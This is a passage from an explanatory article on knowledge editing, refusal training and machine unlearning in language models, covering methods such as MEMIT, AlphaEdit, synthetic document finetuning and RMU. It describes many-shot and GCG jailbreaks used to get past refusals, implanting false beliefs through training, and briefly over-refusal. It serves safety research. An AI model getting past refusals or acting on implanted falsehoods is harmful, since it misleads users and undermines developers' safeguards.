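# Combining knowledge editing, refusal training and unlearning in language models

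## What each intervention changes in the model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the network on a very large body of text. Developers who later want a safer model usually change these weights instead of training a new model. Knowledge editing changes what the model states or assumes about chosen facts. Refusal training makes it decline harmful requests. Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, and keeps the rest.

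A developer might well want one model to have an outdated fact corrected, refuse dangerous requests, and lack expertise in virology in case someone gets past the refusals. These changes all modify the same weights, so one can damage another, which is called interference. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, use the word "intervention" for any such change to a trained model and propose that interventions should be composable, meaning that applying one should not undermine those applied before or after it. They complain that researchers have mostly developed the methods in isolation. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that safety measures can interact in unexpected ways and that stacking several can compound the loss in performance.

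### How a transformer recalls a fact

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds two things to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. The term $a^{l}$ comes from attention, which moves information from one token to another, and $m^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

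In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) roughly located the layers where a model recalls a fact by disabling parts of the model while it completed factual sentences. When the model is given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", early attention layers gather the words of the name into the hidden state of its last token. Feed-forward networks in slightly later layers read that state and add what the model has stored about Jordan. Attention then carries the result to the end of the sentence, where the model produces "basketball". In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the critical feed-forward networks were in layers 3 to 8.

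A feed-forward network behaves something like a lookup table. Its first half turns the hidden state into a key vector $k$, which encodes the subject and the relation. Its second half is a weight matrix $W$, which multiplies the key to give a value vector $v = Wk$ that encodes the answer. This is a rough interpretation, but the direct editing methods all rely on it.

### Editing: rewriting the lookup, or rewriting the reading list

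If facts sit in $W$ as pairs of keys and values, then to change a fact one has to find a new $W$ that returns a new value for its key. The difficulty is that the same matrix also holds a great many other facts. MEMIT, the method of Meng and colleagues, treats this as a least-squares problem, the same mathematics that fits a straight line through scattered points:

$$W_1=\arg\min_{W}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W k_i-m_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert W k_i-m_i\rVert^2\right)$$

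The first sum covers the $n$ associations already in the matrix and the second covers the $u$ new ones; $m_i$ is the value that key $k_i$ should return. The problem has an exact solution. The change to the old weights is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\left(C_0+K_1K_1^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ is the gap between the values the editor wants and the values the old weights return, and $C_0$ summarises the old keys. The inverse shrinks the update in directions that old keys use heavily. Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from a random sample of inputs and scale it by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much old knowledge counts against new.

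They also spread each edit over several layers. For each new fact, an optimiser first finds a hidden state $z$ at the last of these layers that would make the model give the desired answer. The edited layers then close the gap between the current hidden state and $z$ in steps, starting with the lowest. With six layers, the lowest closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the top one closes the rest. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J this way, and the edited model answered 96.7% of the prompts correctly, compared with 26.4% before editing.

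In MEMIT the old facts are one term in a sum, and a large enough batch of edits can outvote them. AlphaEdit takes the compromise away. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from a simple observation: if $K_0$ holds the keys of the knowledge to preserve, and the change satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, and every preserved key returns exactly what it returned before. Changes of this kind make up the null space of $K_0$. To find it, Fang and colleagues encode 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as keys, compute the directions those keys leave almost unused, and build from them a projection matrix $P$. Any update multiplied by $P$ stays within those directions. The edit then solves

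$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new values $V_1$, the second keeps the change small, and the third preserves the facts edited in earlier rounds, whose keys are $K_p$. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of edits, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT.

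The guarantee is approximate, because "almost unused" means below a cut-off, and it covers only knowledge that resembles the sample. The sample consists of encyclopaedia facts, so the mathematics does not protect a model's tendency to refuse. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found the same figures at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 the success rate on the same model had dropped to 49%. On the small model Gemma 2, it was only 45% at 2,000 edits, probably because that model rescales the output of each feed-forward network and so distorts the update.

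Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) makes no attempt to locate a fact. It gives the model new reading matter instead. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, offer a harmless example: implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They begin with a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for each type, then full drafts, which it criticises and revises. The developer trains the target model on the results as if they were ordinary text, by minimising

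$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDF}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{d}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token $d_t$ of document $d$, given the tokens before it. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages; they also put a marker at the head of each synthetic document. Without these precautions the model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Smaller runs are also in use: the experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained comparison models on 10,000 documents per fact, in a single pass.

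SDF and AlphaEdit differ in how consistently the edited model uses the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues asked edited models to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer relied on. Across 24 false facts, models edited with SDF usually used the implanted claim in tasks like these, though less reliably when the claim was absurd. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. A model can therefore state the implanted claim when asked directly but fail to use it in other tasks, and this may also be true when an edit appears to have survived a later intervention.

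### Refusal training: changing the reply

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse of language models. In its simplest form a developer collects harmful requests $x$, writes a refusal $\tilde{y}$ for each, and trains on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)\right]$$

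Minimising this loss raises the probability of the refusal. Since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, the total probability of all other replies falls. Developers normally add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data, because a model trained only on refusals starts to over-refuse, declining requests it should fulfil.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from comparisons. Each training example has a request, a preferred reply $y_w$ (here the refusal) and a rejected reply $y_l$ (here the harmful answer). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

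$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. Each fraction measures how much a reply's probability has changed since training began. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it falls if the refusal becomes more likely, the harmful answer becomes less likely, or both. In reinforcement learning, a third option, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

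Refusal training does not target the knowledge behind the harmful answer. A common worry, which Li and colleagues also raise, is therefore that an adversary who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the training) can still access that knowledge.

### Unlearning: pushing the knowledge out

Unlearning methods start from two collections of text. The forget set $D_F$ contains what the model should lose, and the retain set $D_R$ stands for what it should keep. Gradient ascent, the oldest approach, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set by minimising

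$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy classifier that training pushes just as hard on examples the model has already forgotten. In language models, they saw what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general ability quickly dropped to nothing and the output turned to gibberish.

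Gradient difference adds a counterweight, the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This helps, but the first term is still bottomless. Negative preference optimization (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, repairs the forget term itself. They take the DPO loss, treat the forget-set answer as the rejected reply, and delete the preferred one:

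$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient ascent gradient with a weight on each example, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, it is about 0.18 once an answer has a tenth of its original probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO is closely related to refusal training by DPO, but it never specifies what the model should answer instead.

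Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) leaves output probabilities aside and works on hidden states. With $h(x)$ for the hidden states at one chosen layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is random. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as a unit vector built from numbers between 0 and 1, chosen before training and held fixed. The constant $c$ sets how far the hidden state is pushed, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. On hazardous text, the hidden state moves toward a meaningless point, which leaves later layers without useful information. On all other text, it stays where it was. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for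 Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU changes only a few consecutive feed-forward layers, so it takes little compute. RMU therefore operates on the same kind of component as MEMIT, and possibly on the same layers.

### WMDP and MMLU

Researchers usually test whether hazardous knowledge has been removed with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity published by Li and colleagues. Random guessing scores 25%, so a successfully unlearned model should score near that. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because a public list of the dangerous items would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues compared the public questions with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to release, and models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. They also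 caution that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning ability to put the pieces together. Experimenters often leave out chemistry. Kolbeinsson and colleagues, for example, average the scores on the biology and cybersecurity parts, which contain 3,260 questions in all.

WMDP scores need to be read together with scores on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects. CUT, an early method from Li and colleagues, steered hidden states along a direction from "expert" to "novice", where RMU uses a random direction. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU, an older method, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% and reduced MMLU to 45.2%. A high MMLU average can still hide large losses in particular subjects. CUT's losses fell heavily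 on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set.

The WMDP test counts whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its answer. A model that would decline the same question in conversation can still be marked correct, so refusal training can leave a WMDP score high even if the model doesn't reveal the answers in normal use.

### One question, rival targets

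Suppose someone asks a model what temperature to bake a cake at. The original model says 350°F. After a successful edit it says 450°F, and if the edit is deep, it also uses that figure in related tasks, such as designing an oven timer. After refusal training on this question, which stands in here for a harmful one, it says that it cannot help. After unlearning, it can no longer give the right answer, and its output depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent tends to produce repeated words or nonsense, while NPO with a retain loss produces a fluent but wrong answer, perhaps a confident 300°F.

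These outcomes are mutually exclusive. If the edit gives "450°F" a probability of 0.9, all refusals together can have at most 0.1, and training that raises them above that must lower the probability of the edited answer. The two methods' targets for the hidden state also conflict. MEMIT sets the hidden state at the last layer it edits to a vector $z$ that produces the false answer, while RMU, applied to the same text and layer, pushes it toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and it cannot match both. Meng and colleagues prevent such conflicts within a batch of edits by not allowing a list of requests to pair the same subject and relation with two different answers. No comparable rule covers an edit and an unlearning run that different teams prepare months apart.

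More often the targets are different questions, say an edit about cakes and refusals about explosives. Then nothing in the goals conflicts, and any interference has to come through the weights they share. It can also depend on which intervention came first, an effect that Kolbeinsson and colleagues measure as order sensitivity. The possible orders, and the main hazard in each, are these:

| Order | What could go wrong |
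|---|---|
| Edit, then refusal training | The new training overwrites the edit, or the model starts declining the question that the edit was meant to answer. |
| Refusal training, then edit | The edit disturbs weights that refusals depend on, and the model complies with harmful requests. |
| Edit, then unlearning | Unlearning scrambles the hidden states that lead to the edited answer, especially if the edit lies close to the forget set. |
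| Unlearning, then edit | The edit fails to take because the keys it needs are now noise, or it brings back some of the lost knowledge. |
| Refusal training, then unlearning | The model no longer recognises a harmful request well enough to decline it, and produces nonsense or an answer. |
| Unlearning, then refusal training | Further training restores the lost knowledge, while the new refusals hide its return from anyone who only chats with the model. |

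### What people mean by "unlearning"

The edited, refusing and unlearned cake models all no longer output 350°F, so a test that checks only for the old answer would pass them all. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the field relies on this kind of test and, as a result, now uses "machine unlearning" for several different tasks.

One proposal would reserve the term "unlearning" for methods that, given training data $D$ and a precisely specified forget set $F$, produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. It sorts other uses of the term by intent. Gradient ascent and NPO suppress the likelihood of certain outputs, while RMU obfuscates internal representations. Replacing an answer with a false one is knowledge editing, and training a model to say "I don't know" is refusal. Filters applied only at inference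 leave the weights unchanged. By this standard, the usual "unlearning" methods, including gradient difference, do not guarantee unlearning, and WMDP measures the suppression of a capability.

One of the standard unlearning losses listed by Zhang and colleagues has the same formula as the supervised refusal loss. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with an uninformed reply, such as "I don't know", and differs from the refusal loss only in the choice of questions and the wording of the reply.

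Retraining a frontier model for comparison is usually infeasible, but Yoon and colleagues answer that a definition can be right even when it is hard to meet, and that researchers can name the best substitute they have. Others would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, which Yoon and colleagues accept so long as each qualifier has its own standard of evidence. A harder objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong thing to imitate, because it will still contain any information in the forget set that also appears in other documents. That may be acceptable for privacy law, but it plainly isn't for weapons knowledge, where Li and colleagues set out to remove a whole domain using a limited sample of it. The strict definition therefore suits deletion requests better than safety work, where the wider use of the word will probably persist.

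Despite that objection, the evidence is still a problem, especially when someone combines methods. A developer might run unlearning on a dangerous topic and then add refusal training, expecting two barriers. If the unlearning only taught the model to say "I don't know", the knowledge is still there behind two trained refusals, and one good jailbreak may get past both. If the unlearning removed the knowledge, the same jailbreak can't extract it.

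## Using an edit to do the work of unlearning or refusal

The simplest way to avoid interference is to apply fewer interventions, and in principle an edit can replace both unlearning and refusal training. A developer could edit a model to give wrong instructions in place of dangerous ones. An edit could also make the model answer "I don't know", which is much how it would behave after refusal training. Researchers have tried wrong instructions mainly with SDF, and "I don't know" mainly with direct weight editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

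Neither approach has yet replaced a combination of interventions. In the main SDF experiment, the false instructions were a second barrier behind ordinary refusals. The experiments with direct editors used only harmless facts, such as details about authors and contracts.

### Writing documents from a false world

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the pipeline that later SDF work follows. It has the steps described earlier, from the universe context to the final rewriting of each draft, plus one near the start. A language model condenses the universe context into a list of key facts, then plans and writes documents for each one. In the cake example, the key facts might include frozen butter as well as the hot oven, since the false world contains a set of bad baking tips. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku,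 a small commercial model from Anthropic, on about 40,000 of these documents, usually in a single pass. Training on more documents strengthened belief in every model they tried.

The rewriting step looked very powerful when the post came out in April 2025. In June the team found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After the team fixed the bug, rewriting brought only a modest gain. Consistency among the documents seems to matter most. Training on a million tokens of reworded universe contexts worked about as well as training on the same amount of finished documents, at least on the strictest test, in which the model sees the true and false accounts together and has to judge which is more likely.

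That test also shows a limit of the method. Wang and colleagues taught Haiku that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model then used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when given descriptions of both laws, it picked the right one, so the true law was still in the weights. If the method were used for unlearning, an attacker with two candidate recipes might be able to use the model to identify the real one, especially if the false one is implausible.

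### Four dangerous topics

For the unlearning experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that gave wrong information about four topics: making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail, and breaking into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. In one published sample, the model's Molotov cocktail recipe consists of kitchen ingredients such as orange juice and baking soda.

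The trained models still refused direct requests for help with these topics. The team got past the refusals with a many-shot jailbreak, a very long prompt containing 400 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models then almost always gave the false information. The team also tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply. After 250 search steps, GCG also got past the refusals, and the models gave the false information 100% of the time.

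However, GCG failed on the original Haiku and worked only after SDF, which suggests that the training had weakened the refusals. The safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, also fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues describe the trained models as "slightly more harmful", which is fair, but the shortfall from a perfect score grew 2.5-fold, from 0.04 to 0.10.

General ability held up better. The team tested the models before and after training, using MMLU, graduate-level science questions, school mathematics, and tests of factual accuracy, social bias, instruction following and over-refusal, and the overall results were about the same. They also checked the ricin and methamphetamine models separately on MMLU's college chemistry questions, where unintended damage seemed most likely, and found no drop.

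These tests can miss subtler damage. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compared the original Qwen3-8B with 25 models, each trained by SDF on a single false fact. Scores on MMLU and two other capability tests stayed within noise. But the researchers also asked the models whether 48 named entities were real or fictional. Half were real and half were fictional, some famous (such as Hogwarts) and some newly invented. The SDF models had lost much of the original's ability to tell the two apart. The false facts in that study were not hazardous, and nobody has run the same check on the models from the unlearning experiment. A developer who wants to use SDF in a product should probably run this check.

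Wang and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and list problems they left open. A malicious user might check the model's answers against other sources, or a model with a search tool might find the true information. They also didn't test whether further training could recover the true information from the model.

### The same idea applied to a whole field

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a failed attempt to use false documents against all of dangerous biology, a much larger target than four recipes. The researchers had trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, and they hoped the false documents would add to this protection. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, to rewrite the biology papers in the WMDP forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice,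 and the other radically altered the text and filled it with high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the last phase of pretraining.

On multiple-choice questions, the false documents slightly slowed an attacker who tried to teach the model the missing biology. They did not help on the other tests, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats. This surprised the researchers, because false biology should not teach a model correct answers. They guess that the documents made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it exploit flaws in the test. The WMDP biology questions do have such flaws, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance.

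They also suspect that rewriting the papers one at a time failed to create a coherent set of false beliefs. That fits what Wang and colleagues found about consistency. In their pipeline, every document about a topic draws on the same description of a false world, while thousands of separately corrupted papers can easily contradict each other. The two experiments also differ in that the filtered models knew little dangerous biology to begin with, so the false documents had little to overwrite. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about what SDF would do to a model that has the knowledge.

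A smaller experiment in *Deep Ignorance* is closer to the case of a jailbroken chatbot. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter chat models on replies that complied with harmful requests, but incompetently. This was not an effective defence against jailbreaks. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content, was effective on the same models.

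So far, the evidence that SDF can work as unlearning covers only a handful of narrow topics, each with its own carefully written false account. Scaling up would be laborious because every new set of facts needs new documents and another training run.

### Editing an answer into a refusal

Direct editors avoid the documents altogether. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is empty. If $f_{\Theta_0}$ is the original model and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of questions to forget, the edited model $f_{\Theta^*}$ should satisfy

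$$f_{\Theta^*}(x)=\begin{cases}\varnothing & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}\\ f_{\Theta_0}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a reply such as "I don't know". Any editor that can write a new fact can take this reply as its target, and the paper compares five such editors: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. ROME, the predecessor of MEMIT, writes one fact at a time. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate codebook and applies them when a matching question comes in. WISE stores its edits in a side memory, a second set of weights for edited knowledge.

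Li, Wang and colleagues compared these with four unlearning methods. The first two were gradient ascent and gradient difference. The third, KL minimisation, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The fourth, which the paper labels DPO, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.

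The models had to forget 40 questions about the real world, which they had learned in pretraining, or 20 questions about invented contracts, which the team had taught them by finetuning. The score is the share of the words in the correct answer that turn up in the model's reply. Before any unlearning, Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter version) scored 0.82 on the world facts and 1.00 on the contracts. Afterwards the scores were as follows, where low is good for forgotten and rephrased questions and high is good for retained ones:

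| Method | World facts, forgotten | World facts, rephrased | World facts, retained | Contracts, forgotten | Contracts, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
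| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit did best on world facts. It suppressed most of the answers, rephrasing the question brought few of them back, and the model kept most of what it should keep. ROME and MEMIT broke the model by making it forget everything, including the retain set. GRACE made the model forget almost nothing.

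The results were reversed on the contracts, where AlphaEdit destroyed most of the knowledge it should have kept, and gradient difference and "I don't know" training did much better. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and finetuned knowledge differently. The result may also have a simpler cause, because AlphaEdit protects knowledge that resembles its sample of encyclopaedia text, and the invented contracts do not resemble that text. The team also cut the number of samples used for this step to 1,000 to save computing power, which may have weakened the protection.

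Two further results make the case for AlphaEdit look weaker. On the newer Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit left a score of 0.52 on the world facts it was supposed to remove, though gradient difference did far worse at 0.97. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit's advantage over gradient difference shrank as the number of facts to forget grew. With 80 facts, gradient difference scored 0.17 on forgotten questions and 0.76 on retained ones, close to AlphaEdit's 0.11 and 0.75. With 100, gradient difference scored zero on forgotten questions and 0.78 on retained ones. Unlike the editing methods, though, gradient difference needs a retain set.

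MEMIT's problem was easy to fix. Ordinary edits each need their own answer, but many questions to be forgotten can share one refusal, so the team joined them in groups of five and gave each group a single "I don't know". This reduced 80 edits to 16, and MEMIT then scored 0.05 on the forgotten questions and 0.70 on the retained ones. With groups of ten, the joined questions were too long, and the score on the forgotten questions went back up to 0.59.

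The quality of the refusals also varied. After AlphaEdit, the model sometimes answered with odd fragments such as times of day. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore had the model write a refusal for each question in advance that mentioned the subject, such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." With 20 facts to forget, this cut AlphaEdit's score on rephrased questions from 0.21 to 0.10, and 20 human raters found the refusals more relevant to the question. WISE's refusals also became more relevant, but its score on forgotten questions rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

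### Why another study found less

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic result with an overlapping set of methods. They used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, researchers can train a reference model that has never seen the ones to be forgotten, then measure how closely an edited model resembles it. This measure, forget quality, comes from a statistical test comparing how much more probability each model assigns to right answers than to wrong ones. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference between the two models. A second measure, model utility, covers everything the model should still know. The reference model scores 0.61 on it.

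They edited Llama 2 with ROME, WISE and IKE. IKE changes no weights and instead puts the edits into the prompt as worked examples. They tried each method with three targets: the single word "dummy", a false answer, or an avoidant reply that acknowledges the topic and then talks about another author. Only two of the nine combinations passed the test. IKE with a false answer reached a forget quality of 0.25 and kept a utility of 0.47. ROME with "dummy" reached a forget quality of 0.12, but its utility was 0.15, and in one example the model just repeated "dummy". ROME produced gibberish with the longer targets. None of the four standard unlearning methods passed.

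The studies disagree most sharply about WISE. Li, Wang and colleagues found it to be one of the two best editors, while Hossain and Kagal found that the model still gave the correct answers almost word for word. They explain that WISE stores edits in its side memory, but in their setup the model generates text using only the main memory. Both teams used the same editing software and base model, so perhaps their versions or settings differed. The kind of knowledge may matter too. Models learn about TOFU's fictional authors through finetuning, as they do the contracts, on which WISE was already weak.

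The disagreement about ROME is mostly about wording. Both teams found that it destroyed the model's performance on the retain set. Hossain and Kagal count this as good forgetting with severe damage, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues count it as model failure. IKE's success is of little use to anyone releasing a model's weights, because users can leave out the prompt. Hossain and Kagal found no weight edit that both passed their test and left the model usable.

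Neither study tried to jailbreak the edited models, and the hardest attack in either was rephrasing the questions. Hossain and Kagal cite earlier work which found that facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT could still be recovered from hidden states and through rephrasing. An edit toward "I don't know" could stop a model from answering a few dozen specific questions, such as those about a private person, with little compute. There is no evidence yet that it can keep weapons knowledge from someone determined to get it.

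### A falsehood behind a refusal

Editing a model to answer "I don't know" may add little protection if the model already refuses, since one jailbreak can get past both. Editing in a false answer conflicts with refusal training, because each trains a different reply to the same question, but the false answer can also serve as a second barrier. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model refused in normal use and gave the false answer only after a jailbreak.

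This is the order a developer would want, and simple arithmetic shows when it pays. Let $r$ be the chance that an attack gets past the refusals and $f$ the chance that the model then gives the false version. The attacker gets true instructions with probability

$$p = r\,(1-f)$$

If the edit did not change $r$, any $f$ above zero would reduce the risk. But SDF seems to have raised $r$. Taking the HarmBench shortfalls as a very rough guide, suppose that $r$ went from 0.04 to 0.10. Then the edit reduces the risk on a topic only if $f$ is above 60%, since $0.10 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. A model that "almost always" gives the false version is well above that threshold.

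The falsehoods cover only the subjects the developer chose. HarmBench covers many kinds of harmful requests, and on most of them the edit weakens refusal without making the model's answers false. Even with $f = 1$, the overall risk falls only if more than 60% of attacks concern the covered topics. These figures are illustrative, because a benchmark score is not the probability that a real attack succeeds. Still, they suggest that a developer should measure refusals on all harmful topics after an edit like this, and repair them if necessary. The repair would require another round of training, and the implanted falsehoods would have to persist through it.

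The combination also makes the edit hard to check. The model refuses questions about ricin whether or not the falsehood is still in place, so an ordinary conversation doesn't show whether the edit has lasted. Testers have to get past the refusals, for instance by repeating the original jailbreak after each later change to the model.

Honest users can also encounter the falsehood. A toxicologist or a firefighter may ask a question that is close to a dangerous topic but doesn't trigger a refusal, and the model could then give a wrong answer that causes harm. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of such spillover in their preliminary tests, but say this needs more work.

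### Whether developers should lie to their models

Some researchers think developers shouldn't use the technique even if it works. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected soon after the post appeared that deliberately misleading models is brittle, creates an adversarial relationship, and makes the models more paranoid and distressed. Kulveit compared them to Soviet party members, who could repeat what they read in Pravda at the right moments without necessarily believing it.

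Sam Marks, who co-wrote the post, replied that the first two concerns apply only to widely deployed models, and that a developer could remove most of the harm by telling the model that some of what it learned is false, without saying which parts. Marks compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains some false material, so that a student who wanted to build a weapon would be likely to fail. Marks thought most people wouldn't feel especially wronged by this or stop trusting the professor on other subjects. The post itself recommends telling both a deployed model and the public that the model has undergone SDF.

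Disclosure would defeat the purpose if it let the model work out which of its beliefs were false. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. When Wang and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly. Marks cited this result against the objection that the approach is brittle, but accepted that the question is empirical and could still go either way. A stricter test, which trains a model to spot some of its implanted falsehoods and then checks whether it can spot the rest, may be less reassuring.

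Kulveit was not persuaded by the line between research and deployment, because researchers often want a test to look as much like deployment as possible, and a deployed model may suspect that it is in a test. Lies told to research models can therefore damage trust elsewhere. Marks conceded some uncertainty on this point. Kulveit was also concerned about lying to models through finetuning. Models encounter plenty of lies in web text and from users, which nobody can prevent, but developers use finetuning to tell a model what they actually want from it. In a passage that Kulveit says is mostly the work of AI models, the reply adds that disclosure might then make things worse, because it tells the model that even its most trusted source of information is unreliable. Both sides had a practical reason to care about this, since developers may one day need a model to believe a promise they make to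 it.

How serious this objection is depends on what else developers use SDF for. Anthropic has since reported experiments that use it to align its Claude models, with documents that agree with the principles it wants Claude to follow. If developers use the same kind of document to teach a model both its values and false chemistry, a model that learns to doubt the chemistry might also doubt the values. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is a reason to prefer editing the model to say "I don't know" where that is good enough. Even that is not perfectly honest, since the model may still know what it claims not to know.

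## Applying knowledge edits and unlearning to the same model

When one intervention can't achieve the goals of both, a developer has to apply knowledge edits and unlearning to the same weights. Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the main experiment on this combination. They edited Llama 3 8B to give new answers to short factual questions from the zsRE dataset, such as one asking for the final year of the Atlanta Flames, an ice hockey team. They edited 50 facts at a time and averaged the results over ten batches.

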